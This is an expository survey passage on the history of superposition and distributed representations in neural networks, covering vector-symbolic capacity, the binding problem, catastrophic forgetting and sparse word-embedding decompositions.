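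Symbol vectors can also be strings of bits. *Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009), a tutorial on models developed since the 1990s, uses strings of 10,000 random bits. Addition takes the majority bit at each position. Binding takes the exclusive-or of two strings, which is 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. A second exclusive-or with one of the strings recovers the other exactly.

Two random strings differ in about 5,000 bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Fewer than one string in a million is within 4,760 bits of a given string. The majority vote of three random strings differs from each of them in only about 2,500 bits, because it differs from a string only where both of the others do. This makes it 50 standard deviations closer than an unrelated string. Kanerva suggests recovering the members of a set from their sum by finding the best match, subtracting it and repeating,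 but warns that this works only for small sets.

### Why a sum remains readable

With real numbers, the limit on the size of a set is easy to derive. If each vector has *d* random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of 1/*d*, its length is about 1. The inner product of two vectors, which measures how far one extends along the other, is a sum of *d* products. For two different vectors, each product has an average of zero and a variance of 1/*d*², so the inner product has a variance of 1/*d* and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. In 1,000 dimensions this is about 0.032, so random vectors are nearly orthogonal.

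For 10,000 random vectors, this typical overlap is only slightly above the Welch bound of 0.03, but the worst of the 50 million pairs will overlap by around 0.18.

When *K* of the vectors are added together, the inner product of the sum with one of them has a signal of about 1, from the vector's product with itself, and noise from the other *K* − 1 vectors with a standard deviation of √((*K* − 1)/*d*). For a vector not in the sum, the inner product is only noise, with a standard deviation of √(*K*/*d*). Plate's version has slightly more noise for vectors in the sum, because their lengths are only approximately 1. A natural rule is to count a vector as present if its inner product with the sum is above 0.5. The table applies this rule to 10,000 candidate vectors in 1,000 dimensions.

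| | 10 vectors in the sum | 50 vectors in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise for an absent vector | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Distance from 0 to the threshold | 5 standard deviations | 2.2 standard deviations |
| Chance of a false reading, per absent vector | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 79 |
| Expected false readings | 0.003 | 126 |
| Expected vectors missed | almost none | 0.6 |

With ten vectors in the sum, the set can be read almost perfectly. With 50, the false members outnumber the real ones by more than two to one. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false members to about nine but also excludes about four real ones.

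Plate shows that the dimension needed for a given risk of error grows in proportion to *K*, the number of vectors in the sum, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With ten vectors in the sum, for example, going from 1,000 dimensions to 2,000 raises the number of candidates possible at the same risk from 10,000 to nearly 4 billion. Rosenfeld and Touretzky had already found that the number of candidates grows exponentially with dimension for patterns of on-off units, a scheme Plate describes as a nonlinear version of the same memory.

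A reader who already knows something about the answer can extract more. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analysed sequences in which each position has its own transformation of the symbol vectors. Suppose 50 characters, each a letter or a space, are stored in 1,000 dimensions. The noise is as high as in the right-hand column above, but the reader only has to pick the strongest of 27 candidates for each position, and the paper's formula gives an accuracy of about 98%. The best rate the paper reports for such codes is about half a bit per unit.

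### Chosen vectors and learned vectors

Like Rosenfeld and Touretzky's codes, these schemes have most of the elements of the superposition hypothesis. Plate even applied the idea to features. Each feature can be given a random vector with as many dimensions as the representation of the whole object, instead of its own unit. The vector for a person named Mark, for example, is the sum of a vector for being, a vector for person and a vector unique to Mark. Plate notes that the number of features is then only loosely related to the number of dimensions.

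In a 2023 note published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah separates two ideas within "distributed representation": composition and superposition. Plate's vector for Mark involves both, since it represents a person by several features whose directions overlap.

But Plate chose both the features and their vectors, so the theory, like the capacity calculations for coarse coding, doesn't predict what training would produce. A trained network might keep its most important features orthogonal and let rare ones overlap, or it might represent fewer features and avoid interference.

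The designers also had a list of all the vectors. In Plate's simulations, the clean-up memory was an array of every known item, and the program compared the noisy vector with each one in turn. For the 10,000 candidates above, such an array would contain 10 million numbers. So the sum is compact, but reading it requires a much larger table with a separate entry for each item. A network in superposition would have to filter with its own weights and nonlinear units, and a researcher would have to discover the vectors before reading its activations.

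Frady and colleagues compared random vectors with learned ones by training a network to find its own vectors for storing and retrieving sequences. The network performed no better than the existing schemes, which suggests that random vectors are hard to improve on for that task. But the sequences were random too, so the input had no regularities for the network to learn.

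## The superposition catastrophe and the binding problem

Smolensky and Plate needed binding operations because a plain sum of vectors does not show which items belong together. Other theorists doubted distributed codes for a broader reason. A brain or network often has to represent several things at once, but two distributed patterns active in the same units form a blend that other patterns might also have produced. Later writers call this problem the superposition catastrophe and usually cite a 1986 chapter by the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg.

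The argument goes back at least to the early 1960s, when Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early learning network called the perceptron, gave an example that Martin (2021) retells in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. One unit stands for a triangle, one for a square, one for the upper half of the visual field and one for the lower half. A single shape turns on two units, which describe it correctly. A triangle above a square turns on all four, and so does a square above a triangle.

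### Which items, and which properties

The name covers two different failures. Rosenblatt's example illustrates the binding problem, which also affected Thorpe's code with separate units for colours and shapes. That code produces the same pattern for a red triangle with a blue square as for a red square with a blue triangle, although an observer can tell from the pattern exactly which colours and shapes are present.

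In the other failure, the observer cannot tell which items are present at all. Suppose four items have the following patterns over four units.

| Items | Patterns | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1100 and 0011 | 1111 |
| C and D | 1010 and 0101 | 1111 |

The two pairs have nothing in common, but their sums are identical.

In both failures, two different combinations of patterns have the same sum, but adding units fixes only the second. If each pattern turns on a random half of 200 units, the chance that two given pairs of patterns have the same sum is about (3/8)²⁰⁰, or 1 in 10⁸⁵. The vectors for red, blue, triangle and square still add up to the same total for both scenes, however many units they have, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

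The superposition hypothesis is about ambiguity over which features are present. When features are represented by almost orthogonal directions, it can be possible to tell which of many features are present, but not how they are paired.

### Blends of many words

Speech perception is a hard test for distributed codes, because the first sounds of a word may fit hundreds of candidates. After hearing "capt", people respond faster to words related to either "captain" or "captive", which suggests that both meanings are briefly active. In a local code, each candidate has its own unit, so any number can be active at once. A distributed network can only produce a blend, typically the average of the candidates' patterns. Gaskell (1996), in *Parallel Activation of Distributed Concepts*, calculated how many words such a blend can represent.

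Each word was a random pattern of 200 on-off units, with half of them on. Gaskell measured the distance between a word and the blend as the square root of the average squared difference per unit. With two words in the blend, each was 0.36 away from it, and the nearest of 3,000 other words was 0.53 away. But the gap closes quickly. For *K* random words, the average squared distance is 0.25(1 − 1/*K*) for a word in the blend and 0.25(1 + 1/*K*) for any other word, which gives these distances:

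| Words in the blend | Distance to a word in the blend | Distance to another word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Gaskell defined capacity as the number of blended words at which the nearest of the 3,000 other words is as close to the blend as the average blended word. This definition is generous, because by then many of the blended words are further from the blend than the nearest other word is. Capacity was about eight words with 200 units, and it rose from about four to 32 as the number of units rose from 50 to 800. Gaskell concluded that a distributed model cannot simply reproduce a local model in which thousands of candidates are active, and that experiments on people might therefore distinguish the two.

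Capacity fell when Gaskell made the patterns sparser. With 200 units, it dropped from about eight words to two as the share of active units in each pattern fell from 50% to 5%. The superposition hypothesis depends on a different kind of sparsity, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. The hypothesis requires that few features be present at once, whereas Gaskell varied how many units each word used.

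The drop also seems to come largely from measuring distance. If each unit is on with a probability of 5%, a word has ten active units on average, but at least one of the 3,000 words will probably have no more than one active unit. Such a word is close to any blend of sparse patterns, because most of the numbers in the blend are zero or small. The nearly empty pattern is about 0.14 from a blend of four words, while the four words themselves are about 0.19 from it. Checking whether all of a word's units are active in the blend would work much better. If every word had exactly ten units, Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula gives an expected number of ghosts below 0.1 among the 3,000 other words, even for a blend of eight.

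### Networks that remember lists

Gaskell's patterns were random, so the calculation doesn't show what codes a network would learn if its task required it to hold several items. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained recurrent networks on such a task. These networks receive one item at a time and feed the activity of their middle layer back into it, so earlier items can affect later activity. The middle layer had 200 units. The items were words such as "ban", built from a set of ten initial consonants, ten vowels and ten final consonants. Each network received lists of a fixed length (one, three, five or seven words) and then had to turn on the output unit for every word on the list, in any order.

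They counted a middle unit as selective for a word if its response to that word differed from its response to every other word by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted it as selective for a letter if a gap of more than 0.5 separated its responses to all words with that letter from its responses to all words without it.

With a vocabulary of 30 words, every network learned to recall its lists perfectly. Networks trained on single words had few or no selective units, and the number rose with list length. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and overlapping input patterns, an average of 21 of the 30 words had selective units. When the vocabulary had 300 words, more than the number of units in the middle layer, no unit was selective for a word. Some units were selective for letters, and these were also more common with longer lists. Bowers and colleagues concluded that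 the need to keep several things in short-term memory may help explain why some neurons in the cortex respond so selectively.

Martin, whose thesis Bowers supervised, tried to repeat the experiment. With the original settings, the networks in Martin's software failed to learn the long lists, so Martin changed the training algorithm and the starting activity of the middle layer. The table compares the original results for 300 words with those from Martin's second, closer attempt.

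| List length | Original: accuracy | Original: letter-selective units | Repeat: accuracy | Repeat: letter-selective units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 | 87% | 0 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 | 36% | 0 |

Martin's networks were at least as accurate on the longer lists, yet no unit passed the 0.5 threshold for any letter or word, with either vocabulary. Lowering the threshold for words to 0.1 did not restore the effect of list length. With 30 words, networks trained on single words and networks trained on lists of seven both averaged 39 selective units.

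This shows that a network can do the task without the selective units, but because the settings differed, it does not prove that the original networks lacked them. One possible cause of the difference is the size of the initial connection weights. The original networks started with large weights, which Martin found give a network more selective units before training. When Martin switched to equally large initial weights and updated them after every list, the highest selectivity for a word rose from 0.26 to 0.47.

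Martin also noticed that Bowers and colleagues had measured selectivity only on single words, which is like looking only at the first word of each list. A unit that seems to detect the letter *n* in the first word might respond to something else in later words. In Martin's first experiment, only about a third of the selective units kept the same preference throughout the list.

In a follow-up paper, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained networks to recall words in order and tested them on words they had never seen. A network trained on 30 words recalled lists of those words but failed almost completely on new ones. A network trained on 300 words could recall both, and only this network had letter-selective units. Bowers and colleagues argued that selective codes therefore help a network generalise. But the result weakens their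 earlier explanation, because the network trained on 30 words held several words at once without any selective units.

Removing one of the 33 letter-selective units lowered accuracy on items containing that unit's letter by 25% on average. Martin infers that less selective units also helped represent the letter, since losing the only unit for a letter should have lowered accuracy more.

### What small vocabularies can show

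The larger vocabulary had more words than the middle layer had units, but those words were built from only 30 letters. The networks always had more than enough units to give each letter its own, so the simulations cannot show what training does when a network has more features than units.

The letters were also far from sparse. Each one appeared in a tenth of the words, so a list of seven random words contained about 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, of the letters. According to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's argument about coarse coding, overlapping codes can only do harm at this density. If selective letter units help in this task, the reason may be that half the letters are present at once. The pressure toward selective units would be much weaker in a language model, where most features are absent from most sentences.

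Letter units also leave the binding problem unsolved. "Ban" and "cot" together use the same letters as "bat" and "con". A list of seven words from the 300-word vocabulary would contain all three letters of roughly 40 words that are not on the list. The other units in the network must have carried some information about which letters belonged together, but accuracy was 20%, so they often did not carry enough.

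In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues looked for completely selective units in the image classifier AlexNet and found none. This fits the idea that such units arise only when a network must hold several items, since AlexNet gives each image a single label. It also fits Martin's finding that such units are rare in general.

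Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani, in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, define superposition as the ability to hold in mind several concepts that were learned separately. For example, a person who learned about apples and cars on different occasions can still imagine an apple on a car. By that definition, the evidence from the list networks is inconclusive, because they were trained on lists in which their words appeared together.

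### Synchrony and conjunctive units

Giving every combination its own selective unit would solve the binding problem, but the number of units would grow with the number of combinations. Von der Malsburg had proposed in 1981 to use the timing of activity instead. The neurons for red and triangle fire together, then those for blue and square, and the cycle repeats. New combinations require no new neurons, so a blue triangle is as easy to represent as a red one. Supporters of this approach regard this flexibility as its main advantage.

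Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, accept that simultaneous firing matters but doubt that alternation between groups can be the main mechanism of binding. One objection is that the binding disappears when the firing stops. To remember the red triangle later, the brain would need a lasting record of the combination. If it can make such records efficiently, it is unclear what the timing adds.

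Another objection to synchrony concerns how the rest of the brain would read the code. Suppose someone must press a left-hand button for a red triangle with a blue square and a right-hand button for a blue triangle with a red square. A neuron that receives equal input from all four features gets the same total input in both cases, differing only in timing. It could be wired to respond more strongly when the red and triangle inputs arrive together, but then it is a unit for that combination, which synchrony was supposed to make unnecessary. Most artificial networks could not use synchrony anyway, since their units have activations but no firing times.

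O'Reilly's alternative is to let each unit respond to several combinations. O'Reilly and Busby illustrate this in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* with three colours and three shapes. Six units represent the individual colours and shapes, and a seventh turns on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. The first six units respond identically to a red triangle with a blue square and to a red square with a blue triangle, but the seventh is off for the first scene and on for the second. There are nine such pairs of scenes, and the seventh unit distinguishes the scenes in every pair. Using a separate unit for each combination would take nine units.

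The same trick works for Thorpe's four colours and four shapes, but it takes two extra units. One can respond to a red circle, green square, blue triangle or black star, and the other to a red square, green triangle, blue star or black circle. At least one of them distinguishes the two scenes in each of the 36 confusable pairs. But this depends on each scene having only two objects. If a scene contains three objects, with O'Reilly and Busby's three colours and three shapes each used once, the colours and shapes can be paired in six ways, and a single on-off unit cannot tell all six apart.

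Anyone inspecting the seventh unit by itself would probably call it polysemantic, since it responds to red circles, green squares and blue triangles, which share neither colour nor shape. Its response can be interpreted only together with those of the other six units.

O'Reilly and Busby also tested whether a network could learn such units. Two objects appeared on a four-by-four grid, and the network had to answer questions about what was where and how the objects were related. It had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible inputs. It was roughly 95% correct for familiar objects in new locations after training on about a quarter of the inputs, and about 80% correct after training on a tenth. For two objects it had never seen, the error rate levelled off at about 15%. Many hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relationship, while others represented location or object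 features alone.

These results counter the objection that units for combinations cannot generalise, at least for this small world of 28 possible objects, but they depended partly on the learning method. The best results came from an algorithm that added competition between units and strengthened connections between units active together. Without these additions, a similar algorithm made about twice as many errors, and another failed to learn the task. O'Reilly and Busby also do not think that such units are enough for a brain, which can also attend to one object at a time. Cer and O'Reilly add that the units take a lot of training to form, and therefore assign the rapid binding of new information to the hippocampus.

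### Binding in transformers

The old argument applies directly to the idea that a network's activations are sums of feature vectors. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding the vectors for the duck and the capybara gives the same sum whichever animal is on top.

One remedy they discuss is to transform each vector according to its role before adding it. If **x** represents the animal on top and **y** the animal below, the scene becomes

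**r** = *A***x** + *B***y**,

where *A* and *B* are two fixed matrices. If *A* copied its input into one half of the units and *B* into the other, this would be Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's proposal of separate groups of units for separate roles. With random matrices, the two groups become overlapping slots in the same units. A feature such as "has feathers" then has one direction for the animal on top and another, almost orthogonal, for the animal below.

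This approach treats the binding problem as a need for more directions. Having two roles doubles the number of directions, which by Plate's calculation requires few extra dimensions. Longer lists need more dimensions because each filled slot adds active features to the sum, which increases the noise.

If transformers bind features like this, methods that search for feature directions will find the same concept several times, once for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. They could make a model harder to control. For example, someone might subtract a direction that predicts toxic text from the activations, while a second direction for toxicity continues to affect the output. Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed possible mechanisms but did not test them on trained models, so their paper does not establish how common echo features are.

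Unlike Rosenblatt's four units, transformers also keep a separate activation vector for each word or word fragment in a text, so "red triangle" and "blue square" need not share a single vector. Information can still move between positions, so the model must keep track of what belongs to what. Wattenberg and Viégas mention evidence from 2023 that language models do this partly with ID vectors, which act as arbitrary labels shared by pieces of information that belong together. A search for meaningful features could easily miss these vectors because the labels do not correspond to anything in the text.

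## Forgetting experiments and overlapping representations

Two patterns can also interfere without being active together. If a network learns them one after the other with the same weights, learning the second can erase the first. In the late 1980s, psychologists found that this could happen so fast and so completely that they called it catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Many connectionists came to blame it on overlapping representations.

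### Ones, twos and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught simple arithmetic to a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Three adjacent units out of twelve represented each digit, so neighbouring digits shared two units. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 therefore differed in only two units, although the answers are different.

The network first learned the "ones", such as 1 + 3 and 9 + 1, until it made no mistakes. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it only on the "twos". Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two, as Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) report in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports a further decline, to 20% within five trials, 1% after five more and zero by the fifteenth. But the network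 learned all the sums without trouble when they were available from the start, in random order.

People usually forget more slowly than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory for the first list declined gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar pair of lists. O'Reilly and McClelland plotted the two sets of results side by side, and describe some interference in people and a catastrophic level in the network.

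The contrast has exceptions. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning movements showed catastrophic interference under some conditions but not others. French's review also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, as if they had kept nothing from the first stage.

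Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied a different task, distinguishing previously seen items from new ones. The networks learned to reproduce each item they received, so they should reproduce familiar items more accurately than unfamiliar ones. They rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned others. More training also did not steadily improve their ability to tell old items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. According to French's review, this can happen because a network that has learned to reproduce enough patterns will reproduce almost any pattern, including ones it has never seen.

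### How learning one item changes another

A single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it has two inputs, both with a weight of 0.5, and has learned to output 1 for an old item, (1, 1). A new item, (1, 0), should produce 0 but produces 0.5, so the error (the target minus the output) is −0.5.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times that weight's input. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first weight falls by 0.1 to 0.4. The second doesn't change, because its input was zero. The new item's output improves from 0.5 to 0.4, but the old item uses the first weight too, and its output drops from 1 to 0.9. In general, one training step on the new item changes the old item's output by

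learning rate × error × (old · new),

where the last factor is the dot product of the two inputs. If training continues until the new item is correct, the total change is

initial error × (old · new) / (new · new).

Here that is −0.5 × 1/1, so the old item's output ends up at 0.5. A lower learning rate spreads the damage over more steps without reducing the total, unless the old item is presented again in the meantime.

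Sharing weights does no damage if the items are orthogonal, as McClelland and Rumelhart's two eight-unit patterns were. If the new item is (1, −1), with a target of 1, training moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), but the two changes cancel for the old item, (1, 1), and its output is still 1. This cancellation requires negative numbers. If all activations lie between 0 and 1, as they did in most of these networks, two patterns have a dot product of zero only when they have no active unit in common.

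The damage also depends on the network's error on the new item. If the network already gets the item right, training on it changes nothing, however much it overlaps with old ones. The worst case is a new item that resembles an old one but needs a different response. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's example, a network that pronounces written words gets worse at "tint" when it trains on "pint".

In a network with a middle layer, the same calculation applies to the output weights, with middle-layer activations in place of the inputs. This may explain why Hetherington and Seidenberg found about the same forgetting with 13, 25 and 50 middle units, even though a bigger layer might seem to leave more room for new items. If each item turns on a random half of the units, then (old · new) / (new · new) is about one half for a layer of any size.

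### Sharpening the middle layer

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that overlap between representations directly causes forgetting and that reducing the overlap would reduce the forgetting. French measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.3. This measure differs from the dot product, but for activations between 0 and 1, both are zero exactly when no unit is active in both patterns.

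French's remedy, activation sharpening, concentrates each pattern in a few units. For each item, the program moves the activations of the *k* most active middle units a fifth of the way towards 1 and all the others a fifth of the way towards 0. An activation of 0.9 becomes 0.92, for example, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.16. The program then adjusts the weights into the middle layer to make the sharpened pattern more likely next time, before ordinary training. A unit that is almost off contributes little to the output and its outgoing weights hardly change, so training on a sharpened item affects fewer of the weights that other items depend on.

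The test network had eight input, eight middle and eight output units. It learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, and French counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the first eleven. He averaged the counts over twenty runs, each stopped at 500 cycles.

| Units sharpened | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles to relearn | 330 | 81 | 53 | 175 | 326 | 346 |

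Sharpening two units cut the relearning time by 84%. French suggested choosing the smallest *k* that gives each association its own set of *k* units. Eight units form eight sets of one unit and 28 sets of two, so twelve associations need *k* = 2, which was also the best value in the experiment.

These figures measure how fast the network recovered an association, which is weaker evidence than showing that the network never lost it. French also expected sharpening to make the network generalise less well, because each response uses less information, but did not measure this effect in the paper. The 1999 review cites later work in which sparse codes did worsen generalisation and made items harder to tell apart. It adds that sharpening worked only if there were not too many patterns to learn. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*,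 warned that a sharpened network may often fail to learn its list in the first place, because items within the list can develop overlapping patterns.

Overlap can also be reduced without making patterns sparse. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes prototype biasing, a later method of French's that pushes the middle-layer patterns of successive items apart when their target outputs differ. The resulting patterns were well separated but still spread over many units, and forgetting fell significantly. French's review also notes that memory models based on convolution and correlation, the operations Plate used for symbols, forget gradually although their representations are fully distributed. Different items in these models are nearly orthogonal even though they share every unit.

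### Overlap or order

McCloskey and Cohen's network could learn both sets of sums when they were mixed, so it had enough weights for all of them. Perhaps the order of training caused the forgetting.

The linear unit shows how much the order of training can matter. Weights of (0, 1) give the correct outputs for both items, which are 1 for the old item (1, 1) and 0 for the new item (1, 0). After training on the old item and then the new one, the weights are (0, 0.5) and the old item's output is 0.5. Repeating this sequence changes the weights to (0, 0.75) and the old item's output to 0.75. Another round brings the output to 0.875. Each round halves the remaining error on the old item, although the dot product of the two items stays the same.

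Hetherington and Seidenberg found that less rigid training had a similar effect on the arithmetic network. They first repeated the original experiment with 16 ones, and the average number correct fell from 16 to 8.6 after one run through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then introduced new sums gradually while phasing out old ones. The ones appeared in the first four stages of training but not the fifth. After 35 more runs without any ones, including 2,730 trials on other sums, the network still got 91% of the ones right. They argued that children learn arithmetic in a similar way, since worksheets mix new and old problems.

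They also found that forgetting was less complete than it looked. When they retrained the network on the ones after the twos, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 86% in three runs. Not all of this speed came from memory, since the network did about as well over the first five runs on the "threes", which it had never seen. But over 25 runs it relearned the ones significantly faster than it learned the threes, so the old weights must have kept some information about the ones.

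Murre tested the effect of training order more systematically. A network with five middle units learned to reproduce ten random patterns of eight numbers. After learning them strictly one at a time, it reproduced them less accurately than it had before any training. Rehearsing the three or four most recent patterns along with each new one was hardly better than teaching the patterns in two blocks of five. Rehearsing the same number chosen at random from all the earlier patterns left only slight forgetting.

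Murre nevertheless concluded that overlap was the underlying cause. In this view, every successful remedy works by making the middle-layer patterns of successive items more orthogonal, and rehearsal works because it lets the network keep old and new patterns apart. This seems right for sharpening, which was designed to do that. It is a plausible inference for rehearsal, but the simulations measured recall, not overlap, and rehearsal stopped the linear unit from forgetting without changing the overlap.

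Other evidence shows that overlap matters when the order of training is fixed. ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, has middle units that respond only to inputs near a preferred point. French reports that widening the region each unit responds to, which increases overlap, also increases interference. Forgetting of this kind therefore seems to require both overlap and sequential training without enough rehearsal. Without overlap, the order of training makes no difference, and with enough rehearsal a network can learn overlapping items as long as some set of weights suits them all.

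The forgetting experiments have limited implications for the superposition hypothesis because networks normally train on shuffled data, in which old items keep coming back. The experiments suggest that later training on a narrower set of data could damage overlapping features, but they give no reason to think that training on shuffled data would avoid such features.

### Many models in one set of weights

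Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, found a way to make tasks share weights without sharing directions. Each task has a key, a list with one number for each input, and the network multiplies its inputs by the key before applying the weights. Suppose the keys are random lists of 1s and −1s. To store several trained models, one multiplies the weights of each model by its own key and adds the results into a single matrix. To use a model, one multiplies the input by that model's key. The two multiplications cancel for the chosen model, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. For the other models, the signs stay scrambled. The output is

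*y* = *W*(*k*)*x* + *ε*,

where *W*(*k*) is the matrix of the chosen model and *ε* is the sum of the scrambled contributions from all the others. With suitable keys, these contributions largely cancel.

Cheung and colleagues also show that the models can be trained while they share the weights, and the formula for the linear unit explains why the keys protect them. Suppose the input (1, 1) should produce 1 in the first task and 0 in the second. Without keys, no weights can produce both answers. With the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), the unit receives (1, 1) in the first task and (1, −1) in the second, and weights of (0.5, 0.5) produce both answers.

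Long random keys make the inputs for different tasks nearly orthogonal, like Plate's random vectors. With 1,000 inputs of equal size, the typical overlap is again about 0.03, so correcting an error in a new task changes the old answer by about 3% of that error. If 100 later tasks each start with errors of similar size, the changes partly cancel and add up to around 30% of a typical error, so the network would still forget, but gradually.

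The scheme works only if the current task is known, because the wrong key retrieves the wrong model. Although the paper's title uses the word "superposition" and the keys are almost orthogonal, the scheme superposes whole models in the weights and uses one at a time. The designers supply the keys, as Plate supplied the vectors for symbols.

### Interference in weights and in activations

Catastrophic interference and the interference in the superposition hypothesis both depend on dot products, but they are different problems. Catastrophic interference happens during training and changes the weights, while interference from superposition happens when a network processes an input and leaves the weights unchanged.

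Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.1. When only the first is active, the second also appears slightly active, with a reading of 0.1, until the input changes. If training corrects an output unit's response to the first feature, the unit's response to the second shifts by a tenth of that correction, even if the two features never occur in the same input. This shift remains until further training reverses it. Bowers and colleagues make a similar distinction for memory in the brain, treating catastrophic interference and the superposition catastrophe as two separate reasons why neurons might respond selectively.

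When few features are present at once, they interfere less with each other, but this does not protect the weights from later training. It might even leave a rare feature more exposed, because training seldom returns to it. French's sharpening protected the weights through a different kind of sparsity, in which each item used fewer units.

Bricken's (2025) thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, covers both forgetting and superposition. One chapter breaks a language model's activations into sparse features, and another is about preventing forgetting in networks that learn image categories a few at a time. The experiments suggest that sparse activity alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. A network that kept only its most active neurons did poorly, as did an ordinary ReLU network. Networks with further changes based on sparse distributed memory, Kanerva's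 model of how the brain might store long strings of bits, forgot earlier categories gradually.

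## Word embeddings as sums of word-sense vectors

Connectionists mostly chose the vectors they added together, whereas the vectors in a word embedding are learned from ordinary text. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is nevertheless close to a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. They recovered many of these meanings by searching for about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space.

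### One vector per word

A word embedding gives each word a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Early methods started from a table of counts. Templeton (2020), in *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, describes how Landauer and Dumais recorded how often each word appeared in each document and then compressed the table. Their vectors did best on a synonym test at around 300 dimensions. Word2vec, a popular later method, trains a small network to predict the words around a given word and takes that word's vector from the network's middle layer. GloVe, another common method, factorises a table of which words occur near each other.

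All these methods give a word one vector, however many meanings it has. "Tie" can mean a garment or a drawn match, and every occurrence of either meaning affects the same vector. Researchers who wanted separate vectors for the meanings usually sorted a word's occurrences into clusters and trained a vector for each cluster. Arora and colleagues instead looked for the meanings inside the existing vector. They say they were inspired by the discovery that simple arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies, and by earlier work that rewrote word vectors as sparse sums.

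### Arithmetic with words

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors of a network trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words with the same relationship differ by roughly the same vector. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", one subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and finds "queen", the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones.

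Most of the 8,000 grammar questions were harder than they look, because the program had to pick each answer from a vocabulary of 82,000 words. An example is "see is to saw as return is to what?" The best vectors, with 1,600 dimensions, gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 16.2% for vectors with 80 dimensions. Random guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time. The method did much better on verbs (62%) than on adjectives (24%).

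If the vector for "king" were a royalty vector plus the vector for "man", and the vector for "queen" were the same royalty vector plus the vector for "woman", then king − man + woman would equal queen exactly. The analogies therefore suggest that some features of words correspond to directions that can be added together. But they are not evidence that there are more features than dimensions. The tests covered eight grammatical relations and 69 relations of meaning, which could all be orthogonal in a space of several hundred dimensions.

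### Longer and sparser vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, wanted word vectors that looked more like the categories linguists use. They applied sparse coding, which rewrites each vector as a sum of vectors called atoms. If *x* is a word's original vector, the columns of *D* are the atoms and *a* is the word's list of coefficients, the method chooses *D* and *a* to minimise the total, over all words, of

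‖*x* − *Da*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁,

plus a small penalty that keeps the atoms from growing. The first term is the squared error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes many coefficients to exactly zero.

With 3,000 atoms, the method turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91% of which were zero. To test whether the new coordinates were meaningful, Faruqui and colleagues asked people to find the intruder among five words, four of which scored highest on one coordinate while the intruder scored low. For example, "identity" was the intruder among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Averaged over four kinds of embedding, people found the intruder 57% of the time with the original coordinates and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The sparse vectors also did better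 as inputs to other programs, with an average score of 75.2 over seven language tasks, compared with 71.0 for the original vectors.

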